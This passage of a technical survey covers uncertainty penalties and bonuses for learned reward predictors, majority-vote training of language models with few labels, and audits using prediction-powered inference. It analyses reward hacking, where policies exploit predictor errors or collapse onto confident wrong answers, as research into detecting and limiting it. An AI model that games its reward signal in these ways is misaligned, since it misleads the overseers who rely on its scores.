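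| Walker2d, random and expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

The penalty helped in every row. It helped most where the labels came from an expert and the unlabeled steps came from random behavior, which is where a penalty should help. But the true rewards did worse than the pessimistic predictions in all six rows, and far worse in some. Something other than accurate rewards must explain part of these scores, so they are weak evidence that the penalty made the rewards better.

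The comparison is clearer on the door and drawer tasks, where training on pessimistic predictions gave an average score of 119, compared with 106 for plain predictions, 113 for true rewards and 57 for zeros. Almost all of the gain over plain predictions came from opening a drawer, where the score rose from 103 to 154 and results with plain predictions varied widely between runs. In four AntMaze settings, pessimistic predictions averaged 41 and plain predictions 29. Selecting promising recordings and filling in zeros for the rewards reached 38, so most of the benefit is possible without a penalty.

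Hu and colleagues also set k automatically. They start from the ensemble minimum and subtract a further ku, with

k = 25 · max(m_L − m_U, 0) / |m_L|

where m_L and m_U are the average predicted rewards on labeled and unlabeled data. This rule would be unreliable in the kitchen. With 40 labeled episodes and a standard deviation of 0.3 between scores, the two averages can easily differ by 0.05 by chance. If m_L is 0.5, that gives k = 2.5 or k = 0, depending on the direction. The rule also removes the extra penalty when the predictor rates the unlabeled episodes above the labeled ones, which may be a sign that it is overestimating them.

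### Penalties during language model training

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested three ways of combining five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A 7-billion-weight reward model supplied the true reward and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In half the experiments, they reversed a random 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The policy had 1.4 billion weights, and most of the reward models had 44 million.

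In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final true reward over an average single model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where zero falls on the judge's scale, so the shape of the curves is more informative. With clean labels, true reward did not fall under any of the three ensemble rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty). With noisy labels, it eventually fell when the ensemble used the mean, but not when it used either of the other two. Much of the gain therefore came from averaging, and pessimism mattered mainly when the labels were noisy.

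In reinforcement learning, neither pessimistic rule prevented overoptimization by itself, but both did when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly limited the policy's true reward. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20 percent when it trained with the variance penalty.

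Eisenstein and colleagues found much less difference between the mean and the pessimistic rules. The two studies used different models, tasks and amounts of label noise, and it's hard to say which of these explains the discrepancy. For the kitchen engineers, both results suggest comparing any penalty with the plain ensemble mean, because comparing it with a single predictor would mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of averaging.

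### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how these rules relate to each other. Instead of a single score, they start from a distribution of plausible rewards, such as the scores of the ensemble members. An imaginary adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays α for each unit of KL divergence from the original. After the adversary has made its best choice, the average reward plus that payment equals

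−α log E[exp(−R/α)]

where E is the average over plausible rewards R. When α is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As α approaches zero, it gives the ensemble minimum. For a normal distribution it is exactly

R̂ − u²/(2α)

which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with a multiple of 1/(2α). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same α that penalizes the policy's KL divergence, which would leave one setting fewer to tune. They acknowledge that the two penalties do different jobs and need not have the same strength.

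In the example, B has a higher reward than A when α is below about 0.32. At α = 0.1, the exact formula gives A a reward of 0.56 and the normal approximation gives 0.54. At α = 0.05, the exact value is 0.48 but the approximation is 0.29, which is lower than any member's score. The approximation is therefore too pessimistic when α is small and one member is far from the rest.

When an ensemble has few members, a single low score can dominate the exact formula. A variance estimated from few members is also noisy, but Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles. They ran no experiments, so it is unclear whether tying the two penalties together works in practice.

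A second derivation in the paper gives the same formula with the signs reversed. For a normal distribution it becomes R̂ + u²/(2α), so uncertainty raises the reward. A policy that maximizes expected true reward for a single decision would use the plain mean. Engineers therefore can't choose between pessimism and optimism from the mathematics alone, and have to consider what will happen after the policy acts.

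### Why optimism suits data still to come

Suppose the engineers think A's true score is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.40, and B's is 0.72. If the expert won't score any more episodes, B is the better choice, since A averages 0.65. But if the expert will score the robot's next attempt, trying A once reveals its true score. The robot can then repeat A if it scored 0.90 and return to B otherwise, for an average of 0.81. Compared with choosing B every time, the trial scores 0.07 lower on average, and each later episode scores 0.09 higher.

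A pessimistic robot never finds this out. It repeats B, so the expert scores more episodes of B and the predictor stays uncertain about A. An estimate that is too low can last forever because the robot avoids the behavior that would correct it.

Optimism has a guarantee similar to the one for pessimism. If the true scores lie within βu of the estimates and the robot takes the option with the highest upper bound, its loss is at most 2βu(chosen). The loss can therefore be large only when the chosen option's score is very uncertain, and the expert's score then reduces that uncertainty.

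Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested an optimistic reward called RUNE on simulated robot arms. Three predictors learned from comparisons supplied by a program that knew the true reward. The policy trained on

R̂ + β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ u

where t counts training steps. With β₀ = 0.05 and outputs between −1 and 1, the bonus could never exceed about 0.06. At ρ = 0.0001, its weight halved roughly every 6,900 steps. After each round of labels, RUNE refitted the predictors and recomputed both the mean and the bonus for every stored step. Without this, old steps would keep bonuses for uncertainty that new labels had already removed.

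With 500 comparisons, adding the bonus raised success at closing a door from 80 to 100 percent and at closing a window from 86 to 99 percent. With 10,000, it raised success at pressing a button from 35 to 51 percent. Each figure averages five runs, so a single failed run may account for the improvement on the door. The consistency of the results is more convincing, since the bonus raised success in 12 of the 14 combinations of task and label budget and tied in the other two, where success was already 100 percent. In the main comparison, agents also learned faster with RUNE than with three bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states or transitions.

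Thompson sampling explores without a bonus. When the draw picks a member that overrates A, the robot tries A, and the label corrects that member. *POETS* adapts this to language models by making every member a policy and picking one at random to write each answer. The paper proves that in an idealized version, the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as √T, apart from a factor for how much there is to learn about the reward. If that factor grows slowly, the average loss per round keeps shrinking. To keep members different as new scores arrive, the method weights each score randomly for each member. It draws the weights from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, which works much like bootstrap sampling. The proof and the experiments assume that a reward follows every answer, which is rarely true for the kitchen robot.

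### When the correction comes late

Optimism depends on labels arriving for the episodes it favors. Suppose the expert scores a random 1 percent of new episodes. If the robot starts doing A every time, the average number of unscored episodes before the first check is

1/0.01 − 1 = 99

In one case in 20, about 300 episodes pass before one is scored. On average, the robot tries A 100 times, counting the scored try, and loses an expected 0.07 points each time, or 7 in total. It then needs about 78 later episodes to regain those points, instead of one. Until the expert scores A, the policy algorithm keeps training on the inflated reward and makes A more common. The bonus may also lead the robot to try many other uncertain behaviors at once, all of which the same expert would have to score.

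To fix this, the expert should score each episode that has a high bonus, or one much like it, before the robot repeats that behavior many times. If the expert can't keep up, the engineers should lower β or collect fewer episodes.

Optimism fails altogether if the favored behavior never leads to a label. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example with a small coin nearby and a large coin farther away. The agent sees the coins' rewards only after it presses a button, which takes extra steps. An optimistic agent assigns both coins the same high value, so it takes the nearer one and never presses the button. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers a human supervisor who gives the rewards and may leave. An agent that stays optimistic about outcomes it can't observe has no reason to stop choosing them.

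The kitchen engineers may want both kinds of reward. They could train one policy on optimistic rewards and run it in a test kitchen with plastic dishes, where the expert scores its episodes. A second policy, trained on pessimistic rewards from all the data so far, could work in people's homes. The expert's scores from the test kitchen would gradually reduce the second policy's penalties.

For an optimistic reward, u should leave out aleatoric uncertainty, because a bonus that includes it never disappears.

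### How penalties fail

If u is 0.15 for every episode, subtracting βu lowers all scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. As *POETS* notes, adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy. The exception, as with constant errors in imputed rewards, is when every step has a reward and episodes differ in length, because the constant then changes the totals of longer episodes more. Before training, the engineers should check how much u varies across the recordings and how many pairs of episodes swap order when they apply the penalty.

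The penalty does not lower the score of an error that all the predictors share. If all five score sweeping the dishes onto the floor at 0.90, the lower bound is 0.90 for any β. Singha (2026) states in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that the penalty depends on the assumption that the average error stays below some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. A shared error violates this assumption. Penalizing disagreement can even push the policy towards shared errors, because they become the most rewarding ones left.

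A strong penalty on uncertainty can keep the policy from adopting better behavior. Suppose the robot's old way of clearing the table has an estimated reward of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and a new way has an estimate of 0.75 with an uncertainty of 0.15. The new way scores higher only if the penalty weight β is below 0.25/0.13, or about 1.9. With a larger β, the robot keeps its old behavior and gives up an expected gain of 0.25.

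Adding up a separate penalty for each step can make this worse. Independent step errors of 0.002 mostly cancel over 400 steps, as explained in the section on exploitation, but step penalties of that size add up to 0.8. The engineers should instead add up each predictor's rewards over the episode and then compute the standard deviation of the five totals.

The same thing happens between episodes. Suppose daylight comes from the left in half of the episodes and from the right in the other half, and the predictor is unsure which side deserves a higher score. Every episode gets a penalty, although the errors cancel in the policy's average. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid this by looking for one set of output weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. They prove that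 this is less pessimistic than assuming the worst about each answer separately. Their method, AdvPO, also subtracts the reward of reference answers under the same weights. For a linear head, the penalty becomes

b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where g is the average feature vector of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers, M summarizes the features in the labeled data, and b sets the size of the confidence region. Only the ways in which the policy differs from the reference now count.

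Subtracting a reference also helps with predictors trained on comparisons, which have no common zero. Suppose one predictor scores two answers 1.0 and 0.5, and another scores them 6.0 and 5.5. Both score the first answer 0.5 higher than the second, but the standard deviation between the predictors is 3.5 on each answer. Taking the minimum would use only the first predictor's scores. Subtracting each predictor's score for the same reference answer removes the disagreement. Subtracting each predictor's average over a fixed set of answers removes one overall offset, but not offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. RUNE's bounded outputs limit the size of such differences but don't align the zeros. The kitchen predictors don't need this step because they were fitted to scores.

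Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious offline training makes reward hacking worse later. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model directly on comparisons, each constrained with a different strength to stay close to the starting model. Then they trained each version on the mean score of three reward models and tested it on school mathematics. Their measure of accumulated hacking rose with the strength of the constraint, from 31 to 43 to 146.

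This is weak evidence, partly because three values would come out in increasing order one time in six by chance. The measure counts only the moments when the gap between predicted and true reward was positive. For most of training the gap was negative, which by the paper's definition means that the predicted reward had improved less than the true one. The paper's explanation is that stronger caution makes the model's answers less varied, but the measured variety was almost the same in all three versions, and the proof in the appendix shows the opposite of the stated result. The experiment also doesn't test pessimistic rewards, since the caution was a limit on the first stage of training and the later reward had no uncertainty penalty.

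### Setting β from held-out scores

The value of β is meaningful only if u is scaled correctly, so the engineers should first rescale u with held-out errors, as for the ensemble. If rescaling doubles every u, B overtakes A at β = 0.19 instead of 0.38. They can then choose β in four steps.

1. Cross-validate the whole ensemble on the 40 fitting episodes, so that each one gets an estimate R̂ and an uncertainty u from predictors that never saw its score.
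2. For each episode, compute z = (R̂ − y)/√(u² + σ²), where y is the expert's score and σ is the standard deviation of the expert's noise. This is the overestimate in units of its expected size.
3. Sort the 40 values. For a lower bound that should hold for 90 percent of episodes, take the 37th smallest as β, or zero if that value is negative.
4. Check it on the 20 calibration episodes. About 18 should score above R̂ − β√(u² + σ²).

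If the errors are normal and the uncertainty is correct, β will be about 1.3. If 15 or fewer calibration scores lie above their bounds, the engineers should distrust β or u, because this would happen only about 4 percent of the time if the true coverage were 90 percent. Including σ keeps the expert's noise from inflating β for episodes with a small u. The pessimistic reward subtracts only βu because the policy is meant to achieve a high average score.

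A bound that holds for 90 percent of episodes may still be too strict or too lenient for choosing good ones. The engineers can test this by using held-out predictions to rank all 60 scored episodes by R̂ − βu for β = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, then averaging the true scores of the top 15 in each ranking. If the average for β = 0 is as high as the others, there is little reason to penalize uncertainty on this kind of data. However, chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.05 between the averages of two top-15 lists that share 12 episodes, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

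Both tests use the old policy's episodes, where the predictor is most accurate. A new policy may need a larger β. The only direct way to find out is to train policies with two or three values of β and have the expert score some episodes from each.

For an optimistic reward, the engineers can start with β = 1 and compare the scores of the episodes that the bonus favored with their estimates. Some should score higher than estimated and others lower. If nearly all score lower, the estimates are too high for unfamiliar behavior, and the engineers should refit the predictor or lower β before the robot collects more episodes.

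## Language models trained with few graded answers

When the policy is a language model, an episode is one answer to a prompt. For a math problem, the true reward is usually 1 if the final result matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. A prompt is labeled if it has a reference answer, and most prompts don't have one.

A reference answer provides more rewards than a score from the kitchen expert, because a program can use it to grade every answer the model writes to that prompt, while the expert's score covers a single recording. If training makes ten passes over 1,000 labeled prompts and the model writes eight answers per prompt on each pass, the 1,000 labels provide 80,000 true rewards, all for answers from the current policy.

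### Rewards from the model's own answers

Many methods for this setting compute a reward for unlabeled prompts from the policy's own output, without fitting a reward predictor to graded answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the options. In the most common, majority vote, the model writes several answers, and each gets 1 if it gives the most frequent result and 0 otherwise. Confidence rewards use the model's probabilities instead. Self-certainty, for example, is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all tokens and the model's next-token distribution, so it is high when the model strongly prefers a few tokens.

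These rewards work only if consistent or confident answers tend to be correct. Suppose a prompt asks what a shirt cost before a 20 percent discount if it now costs 80 dollars. The correct answer is 100. In six of eight answers, the model adds 20 percent to 80 and gets 96, and in the other two it gets 100. GRPO, explained in the section on conformal intervals, then computes these advantages:

| Result | Answers | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with true reward |
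|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 6 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 100 | 2 | −1.73 | +1.73 |

The vote reverses every advantage, so this prompt pushes the model towards 96. If the model answers 96 75 percent of the time, a vote among eight answers picks it 89 percent of the time. If the model gives that answer 90 percent of the time, the vote picks it 99.5 percent of the time. Once all eight answers are 96, the prompt stops affecting training. A confidence reward fails in the same way if the model is more confident when it writes 96.

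*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its title from this failure. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the speed for a prompt with two possible results and votes among three answers. If p is the probability of one result, an update changes its log-odds on average in proportion to

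F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so whichever result is ahead gains. At p = 0.75, F is 0.094, close to its maximum of 0.096.

### Why the errors can spread

He and colleagues found that every method that relied only on such rewards first improved the model and then made it worse. The timing of the decline depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. In extreme cases, the model eventually gives the same answer to every problem, which the calculation for a single prompt can't explain. Ding builds on another of their findings, that training on 128 or fewer problems was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

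Ding's explanation is that all problems share some of the model's parameters, such as a general preference for certain numbers. With N problems, a parameter that affects only one of them gets 1/N of the training signal, while a shared parameter collects signal from all of them. More problems therefore give a shared bias more time to grow before the model settles on an answer to each one. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

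λ² N log(F_max / F_start)

exceeded about 2.6. Here λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem, F_max is 0.096, and F_start is the value of F at the start of training. If λ is 0.1 and the model starts with a 62 percent preference for one result on each problem, collapse begins at about 500 problems. Nobody has measured λ for a large language model, so the formula can't yet predict when a real training run will fail. Ding also trained a small Transformer, and removing the shared direction from it prevented the collapse.

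Training on wrong majority votes can also do little harm. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that one update combines many prompts, and that a prompt's own term accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in its output. In the first batch of one run, the majority was wrong on 76 prompts, but the update still raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of them because the rest of the batch outweighed their wrong votes.

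The effect of reward errors depends on whether the errors on different prompts push the model in the same direction. If each true reward flips at random with probability ε, the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this on a small Qwen3 model. With 20 percent of rewards flipped at random, the expected update pointed in almost the same direction as the update from true rewards (cosine about 1). When they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, the cosine fell to 0.29.

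Even so, true rewards led to a better model. After 20 steps, majority-vote rewards had raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while true rewards had raised it to 84.5 percent. In the majority-vote run, the model's answers became much more varied after step 15. Wilson and colleagues did not study that phase, so their results don't rule out a later collapse.

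### TraPO: comparing learning curves

*TraPO* shows that mixing some labeled prompts into training with majority-vote rewards isn't enough. Training on 1,000 labeled prompts plus 3,000 with majority-vote rewards gave slightly lower accuracy than training on the labeled ones alone. *TraPO* therefore uses the labeled prompts to decide which votes to trust.

1. For the first eight passes, the model learns only from labeled prompts. It also answers the unlabeled ones, but doesn't learn from them.
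2. After each pass, the method records a pass rate for every prompt. For a labeled prompt, this is the share of eight answers that match the reference. For an unlabeled one, it is the share that match the majority.
3. The pass rates of a prompt over time form its trajectory. The method averages the trajectories of all labeled prompts and computes the cosine similarity between this average and each unlabeled trajectory.
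4. It keeps an unlabeled prompt if its similarity is in the top 10 percent or above 0.4, and adds its trajectory to the average.
5. The model trains on labeled prompts with true rewards and on the selected prompts with majority-vote rewards. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

The reasoning is that if learning from labeled prompts also helps on an unlabeled one, the model's answers to both should improve in a similar way. The main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics benchmarks and three multiple-choice benchmarks in other subjects. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

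| Training prompts | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 with votes, no labels | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labeled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labeled, 3,000 with votes | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 labeled, TraPO selects from 3,000 | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labeled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labeled, TraPO selects from 12,000 | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labeled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

With about a tenth of the labels, TraPO matched full supervision in mathematics and did better in other subjects. It trailed on two of the nine benchmarks and tied on one, contrary to the abstract's claim that it won on all of them. The fully supervised results, which used 45,000 labels, also come from an earlier paper, and the TraPO researchers suggest that many passes over a small dataset can work better than fewer passes over a large one. They chose the best version of each model on a validation set, which requires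 further labels. The safest comparison is with training on the same 4,000 labels alone. Adding the unlabeled prompts raised scores by 2.5 points in mathematics and 3 in other subjects.

Similarity of trajectories is an indirect sign that a vote is correct. Cosine similarity ignores the level of the pass rates and is never negative here. If the answer 96 gets 75 percent of the votes on the shirt problem in each of eight passes, while the labeled average rises evenly from 20 to 60 percent, the similarity is 0.95, far above the threshold of 0.4. Still, the researchers found that accuracy was more than 40 percent higher on the tenth of prompts with the most similar trajectories than on the tenth with the least similar.

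### GeoMin: comparing features of right and wrong answers

In *GeoMin*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, found that TraPO selected only 12 percent of the unlabeled prompts whose votes were correct. Their method takes the hidden state (the list of numbers a layer computes) at an answer's last token and keeps only its direction, z. It then describes how z differs between correct and incorrect answers to labeled prompts.

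1. For the first 100 of 400 training steps, the model learns only from labeled prompts. In each layer, the method fits one distribution to the directions of correct answers and another to those of incorrect ones. The density of each is proportional to exp(κμᵀz), where μ is the average direction and κ is larger when the directions are closer together.
2. During these steps, it triples the advantages on prompts where the features of correct and incorrect answers overlap, to help the model separate them.
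3. It then adds unlabeled prompts, keeps updating the distributions from the labeled ones, and selects the 10 percent of layers that best separate right from wrong.
4. For each answer k to an unlabeled prompt, it computes dₖ, which is positive if the answer's features are closer to those of correct answers and negative if they are closer to those of incorrect ones. The prompt's score is the average of dₖ over all answers, with the sign reversed for answers outside the majority.
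5. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and keeps a prompt if it more likely belongs to the higher group. The model trains on the prompts it keeps with majority-vote rewards.

In the shirt example, suppose dₖ is −1 for the six answers of 96 and +1 for the two answers of 100. The prompt's score is −1, so the method would probably drop the prompt. If the majority had been right, the score would have been +1. Like TraPO, GeoMin discards the wrong vote but doesn't replace it with the correct answer.

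Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on difficult problems from the DeepMath collection, 10 percent of them labeled, and tested it on the same nine benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, no labels | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| 10 percent labeled, votes for the rest | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| 10 percent labeled, TraPO | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| 10 percent labeled, GeoMin | 47.9 | 69.5 |
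| All labeled | 46.7 | 70.0 |

GeoMin beat full supervision by 1.2 points in mathematics and trailed it by half a point in other subjects. It selected 88.5 percent of the prompts with correct votes, and 89.5 percent of its selections were correct. With labels for only 1 percent of the prompts, it averaged 44.2 in mathematics, slightly above TraPO with labels for 10 percent.

Without unlabeled prompts, GeoMin's mathematics average fell by 1.7 points to 46.2, still close to full supervision and well above simple mixing. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how the method trains on labeled prompts. The fully supervised run used standard GRPO without the tripled advantages, so it differs from GeoMin in training method as well as in the number of labels.

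### Which prompts to label

TraPO and GeoMin start from a random set of labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, ask which prompts are worth labeling. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages:

gap = √[Σₖ (Aₖ − Ãₖ)²]

Aₖ is the advantage of answer k with the true reward, and Ãₖ is its advantage with the majority vote. For the shirt problem, the gap is 5.66, the largest possible with eight answers. The gap would be 5.15 if only one of the two minority answers were correct, and 2.83 if neither were. The gap is zero when the vote is correct, but also when all eight answers share the same mistake. In the second case, a label can't help until the model writes at least one correct answer.

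Since the gap depends on the unknown label, the method, CARE, has to predict it. For every batch of prompts, it takes these steps:

1. A small network estimates the probability that each vote is correct, using the model's hidden states, the lengths of the answers and how the votes divide. In most runs, CARE keeps the 25 percent of prompts with the most reliable votes and multiplies their advantages by this probability.
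2. For the other prompts, another small network predicts how many minority answers are correct, which determines the expected gap. CARE requests labels for the prompts with the largest expected gaps, up to 20 percent of the batch.
3. It drops the remaining prompts, trains the policy, and updates both networks with the new labels.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,400 math problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

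| Labels | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20 percent at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20 percent with the most divided votes, votes for the rest | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20 percent chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All prompts | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labeling randomly chosen prompts was no better than labeling none, because the wrong votes on the remaining prompts still led to collapse. Requesting labels where the votes were most divided, the usual way to act on uncertainty, didn't help either. All the simpler selection rules worked better when the researchers left out the unlabeled prompts. The kitchen engineers should likewise consider dropping episodes whose imputed rewards they can't trust.

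The 20 percent budget applies to each batch, and training passes over the data twice, so up to 40 percent of the problems could get a label by the end.

### Answers that only an expert can judge

Most of these results come from Qwen models, which Wilson and colleagues note improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. A control run with random rewards is therefore also useful here. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TraPO raised average mathematics accuracy only from 17.1 to 20.7 percent, though training with labels for all prompts did no better, at 20.2 percent. CARE has broader support. It matched full supervision in mathematics with Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, and on logic puzzles with the smallest Qwen3 model.

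All the tasks have short answers that a program can check. Wang and colleagues leave code generation, tool use and agentic tasks, where the model acts over many steps, to future work. Methods that need few labels would be most valuable where only an expert can judge the result, as with a legal opinion or a treatment plan, but they lose two advantages there.

Majority voting requires answers that a program can compare. Two good legal opinions rarely match word for word, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable rule for deciding which answers agree. Rewards based on the model's confidence don't need such a rule, but they can reward a wrong answer when the model is confident in it.

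Labeling also takes more work without a reference answer, because the expert has to grade each answer separately. One pass over 1,000 labeled prompts with eight answers each would require 8,000 grades, or about 670 hours of work at five minutes per answer. The next pass would produce 8,000 new answers, which the expert would then have to grade.

In such a task, the engineers would need a reward predictor even for the prompts the expert has worked on. GeoMin's features are a plausible starting point, because the engineers could fit a small head to the model's hidden states using a few hundred answers graded by an expert. But the expert would have to keep grading new answers as training changed the model.

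## Checking the policy with fresh labels

If the kitchen robot's average predicted score rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the robot may be clearing the table better, or it may only be exploiting the predictor's errors. We can't tell which from the predicted score, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system against held-out human judgments.

### The audit sample

The engineers run the current policy, pick some of its new episodes at random and have the expert score them without seeing the predictions. This audit sample has to come from the current policy and can't be used to fit the predictor, or the predictor will look more accurate than it is.

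Suppose the new policy's episodes have an average predicted score of 0.80. The expert scores 50 of them, and the predictions for those 50 are too high by 0.17 on average. The robot's true average is then about 0.63, so it has improved, but by much less than predicted.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this kind of audit on five language model policies and 4,961 prompts. The predictor was an inexpensive AI judge, and GPT-5 supplied the true scores. They fitted a correction to the judge's scores on one policy's answers, then tested whether the average remaining error was zero for each of the other policies. The correction held for three policies but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose true score was 0.31 lower than predicted. When the test fails, they either refit the correction with labels from that policy or refuse to report a score for it.

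Treating the judge's raw scores as true produced 95 percent confidence intervals that missed the true average in all 50 repetitions. Reweighting old answers to resemble a new policy's avoids collecting new ones, but it picked the better of two policies only 47 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for corrected scores on fresh answers. Reweighting did worse because the old policy rarely wrote the kind of answer typical of the new one.

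### Combining labels with predictions

The calculation that gave 0.63 is an example of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

(1/N) Σⱼ R̂(τⱼ) − (1/n) Σᵢ (R̂(τᵢ) − yᵢ)

The first term is the mean prediction over N unlabeled episodes, and the second is the mean overestimate on n labeled ones. The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictor is, as long as both sets are random samples from the same policy and the predictor was not fitted to the n labels. Its standard error is

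√(σ_e²/n + σ_f²/N)

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the predictor's errors and σ_f that of its predictions. With 50 labels, 2,000 predictions, σ_e = 0.15 and σ_f = 0.37, the standard error is 0.023, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.59 to 0.67. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.40, the 50 labels alone give a standard error of 0.057. Matching 0.023 without predictions would take about 310 labels.

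The 2,000 predictions must be for new episodes. A language model can produce that many episodes quickly, but a robot can't. With 200 new episodes, the standard error is 0.034.

If the policy has moved to behavior that the predictor scores inaccurately, the predictions can make the estimate less precise. When predictions and true scores are unrelated, σ_e rises to 0.54 and the standard error to 0.077, which is higher than with labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying every prediction in the formula by a weight λ. With λ = 1 the formula is unchanged, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. The best λ never gives a larger variance than labels alone. The engineers can choose λ using earlier labels, so the choice doesn't depend on the audit sample.

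To show that the policy improved, the engineers need a similar estimate for the old policy. The average of its 60 random scores has a standard error of 0.052. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a method for reducing this error, which fits predictors on different parts of the labels and corrects each one with the labels left out of its fitting. In the paper's tests, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than using half the labels for fitting and half for correction. If the prediction errors still have a standard deviation of 0.15, the old policy's standard error falls to about 0.021. The difference between the two policies then has a standard error of 0.031, so the engineers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.09.

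*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many labels to collect. With the kitchen figures, about 90 labels and 2,000 predictions give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between a policy's average and a fixed target. Without the predictions, the same chance requires about 500 labels. According to the paper, treating predictions as true labels in this calculation makes the sample too small.

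If the engineers use audits to choose among five equally good policies, the winner's estimated score is about 0.027 too high on average, so they need a new sample before they report its score.

### Labels chosen by uncertainty

If the expert scores the episodes on which the predictors disagree most, a plain average over those episodes is biased. Suppose the predictors overestimate reward by 0.02 on 1,800 ordinary episodes and by 0.30 on 200 unusual ones. The average overestimate across all 2,000 new episodes is 0.048. If the expert scores 25 of each kind, the unweighted average is 0.16, which makes the policy look 0.11 worse than it is.

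Reweighting fixes this. Each ordinary label stands for 72 episodes and each unusual one for 8, and with those weights the average is 0.048 again. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give the general formula:

(1/N) Σᵢ [R̂(τᵢ) + (yᵢ − R̂(τᵢ)) · ξᵢ/pᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the chance that the expert scores episode i, and ξᵢ is 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. The engineers have to set and record these chances themselves. The variance is lowest when pᵢ is proportional to the expected size of the predictor's error on episode i. In a survey of Americans after the 2020 election, this method took about 25 percent fewer labels than random choice to reach the same precision, when both used predictions.

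A confident but wrong prediction can distort the estimate. If an episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being scored, the expert happens to score it, and the prediction is 0.9 too high, that label shifts the estimate by 0.45. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the chosen probabilities with uniform ones. With a budget of 50 labels, an equal mix limits the shift to 0.035. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that poor uncertainty estimates can also make the intervals very wide. Choosing episodes by predictor disagreement also misses errors that all the predictors share, so a random sample is safer for an audit.

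### When to check and when to stop

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a stopping rule in a simulation of language model training on shared computers. In 60 percent of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, true quality peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it kept rising. Their rule stops a run after two declines in a row in the true evaluation score and keeps the best version of the policy.

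With a check after every 15 percent of training, the rule caught 99 percent of the failing runs and wrongly stopped 1.5 percent of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point also ended 65 percent of the healthy ones. A rule based on when the training loss leveled off missed more than half of the failing runs. Checking every 5 percent of training saved 24 percent of the planned compute, compared with 10 percent when checking every 15 percent and less than 1 percent when checking every 30 percent.

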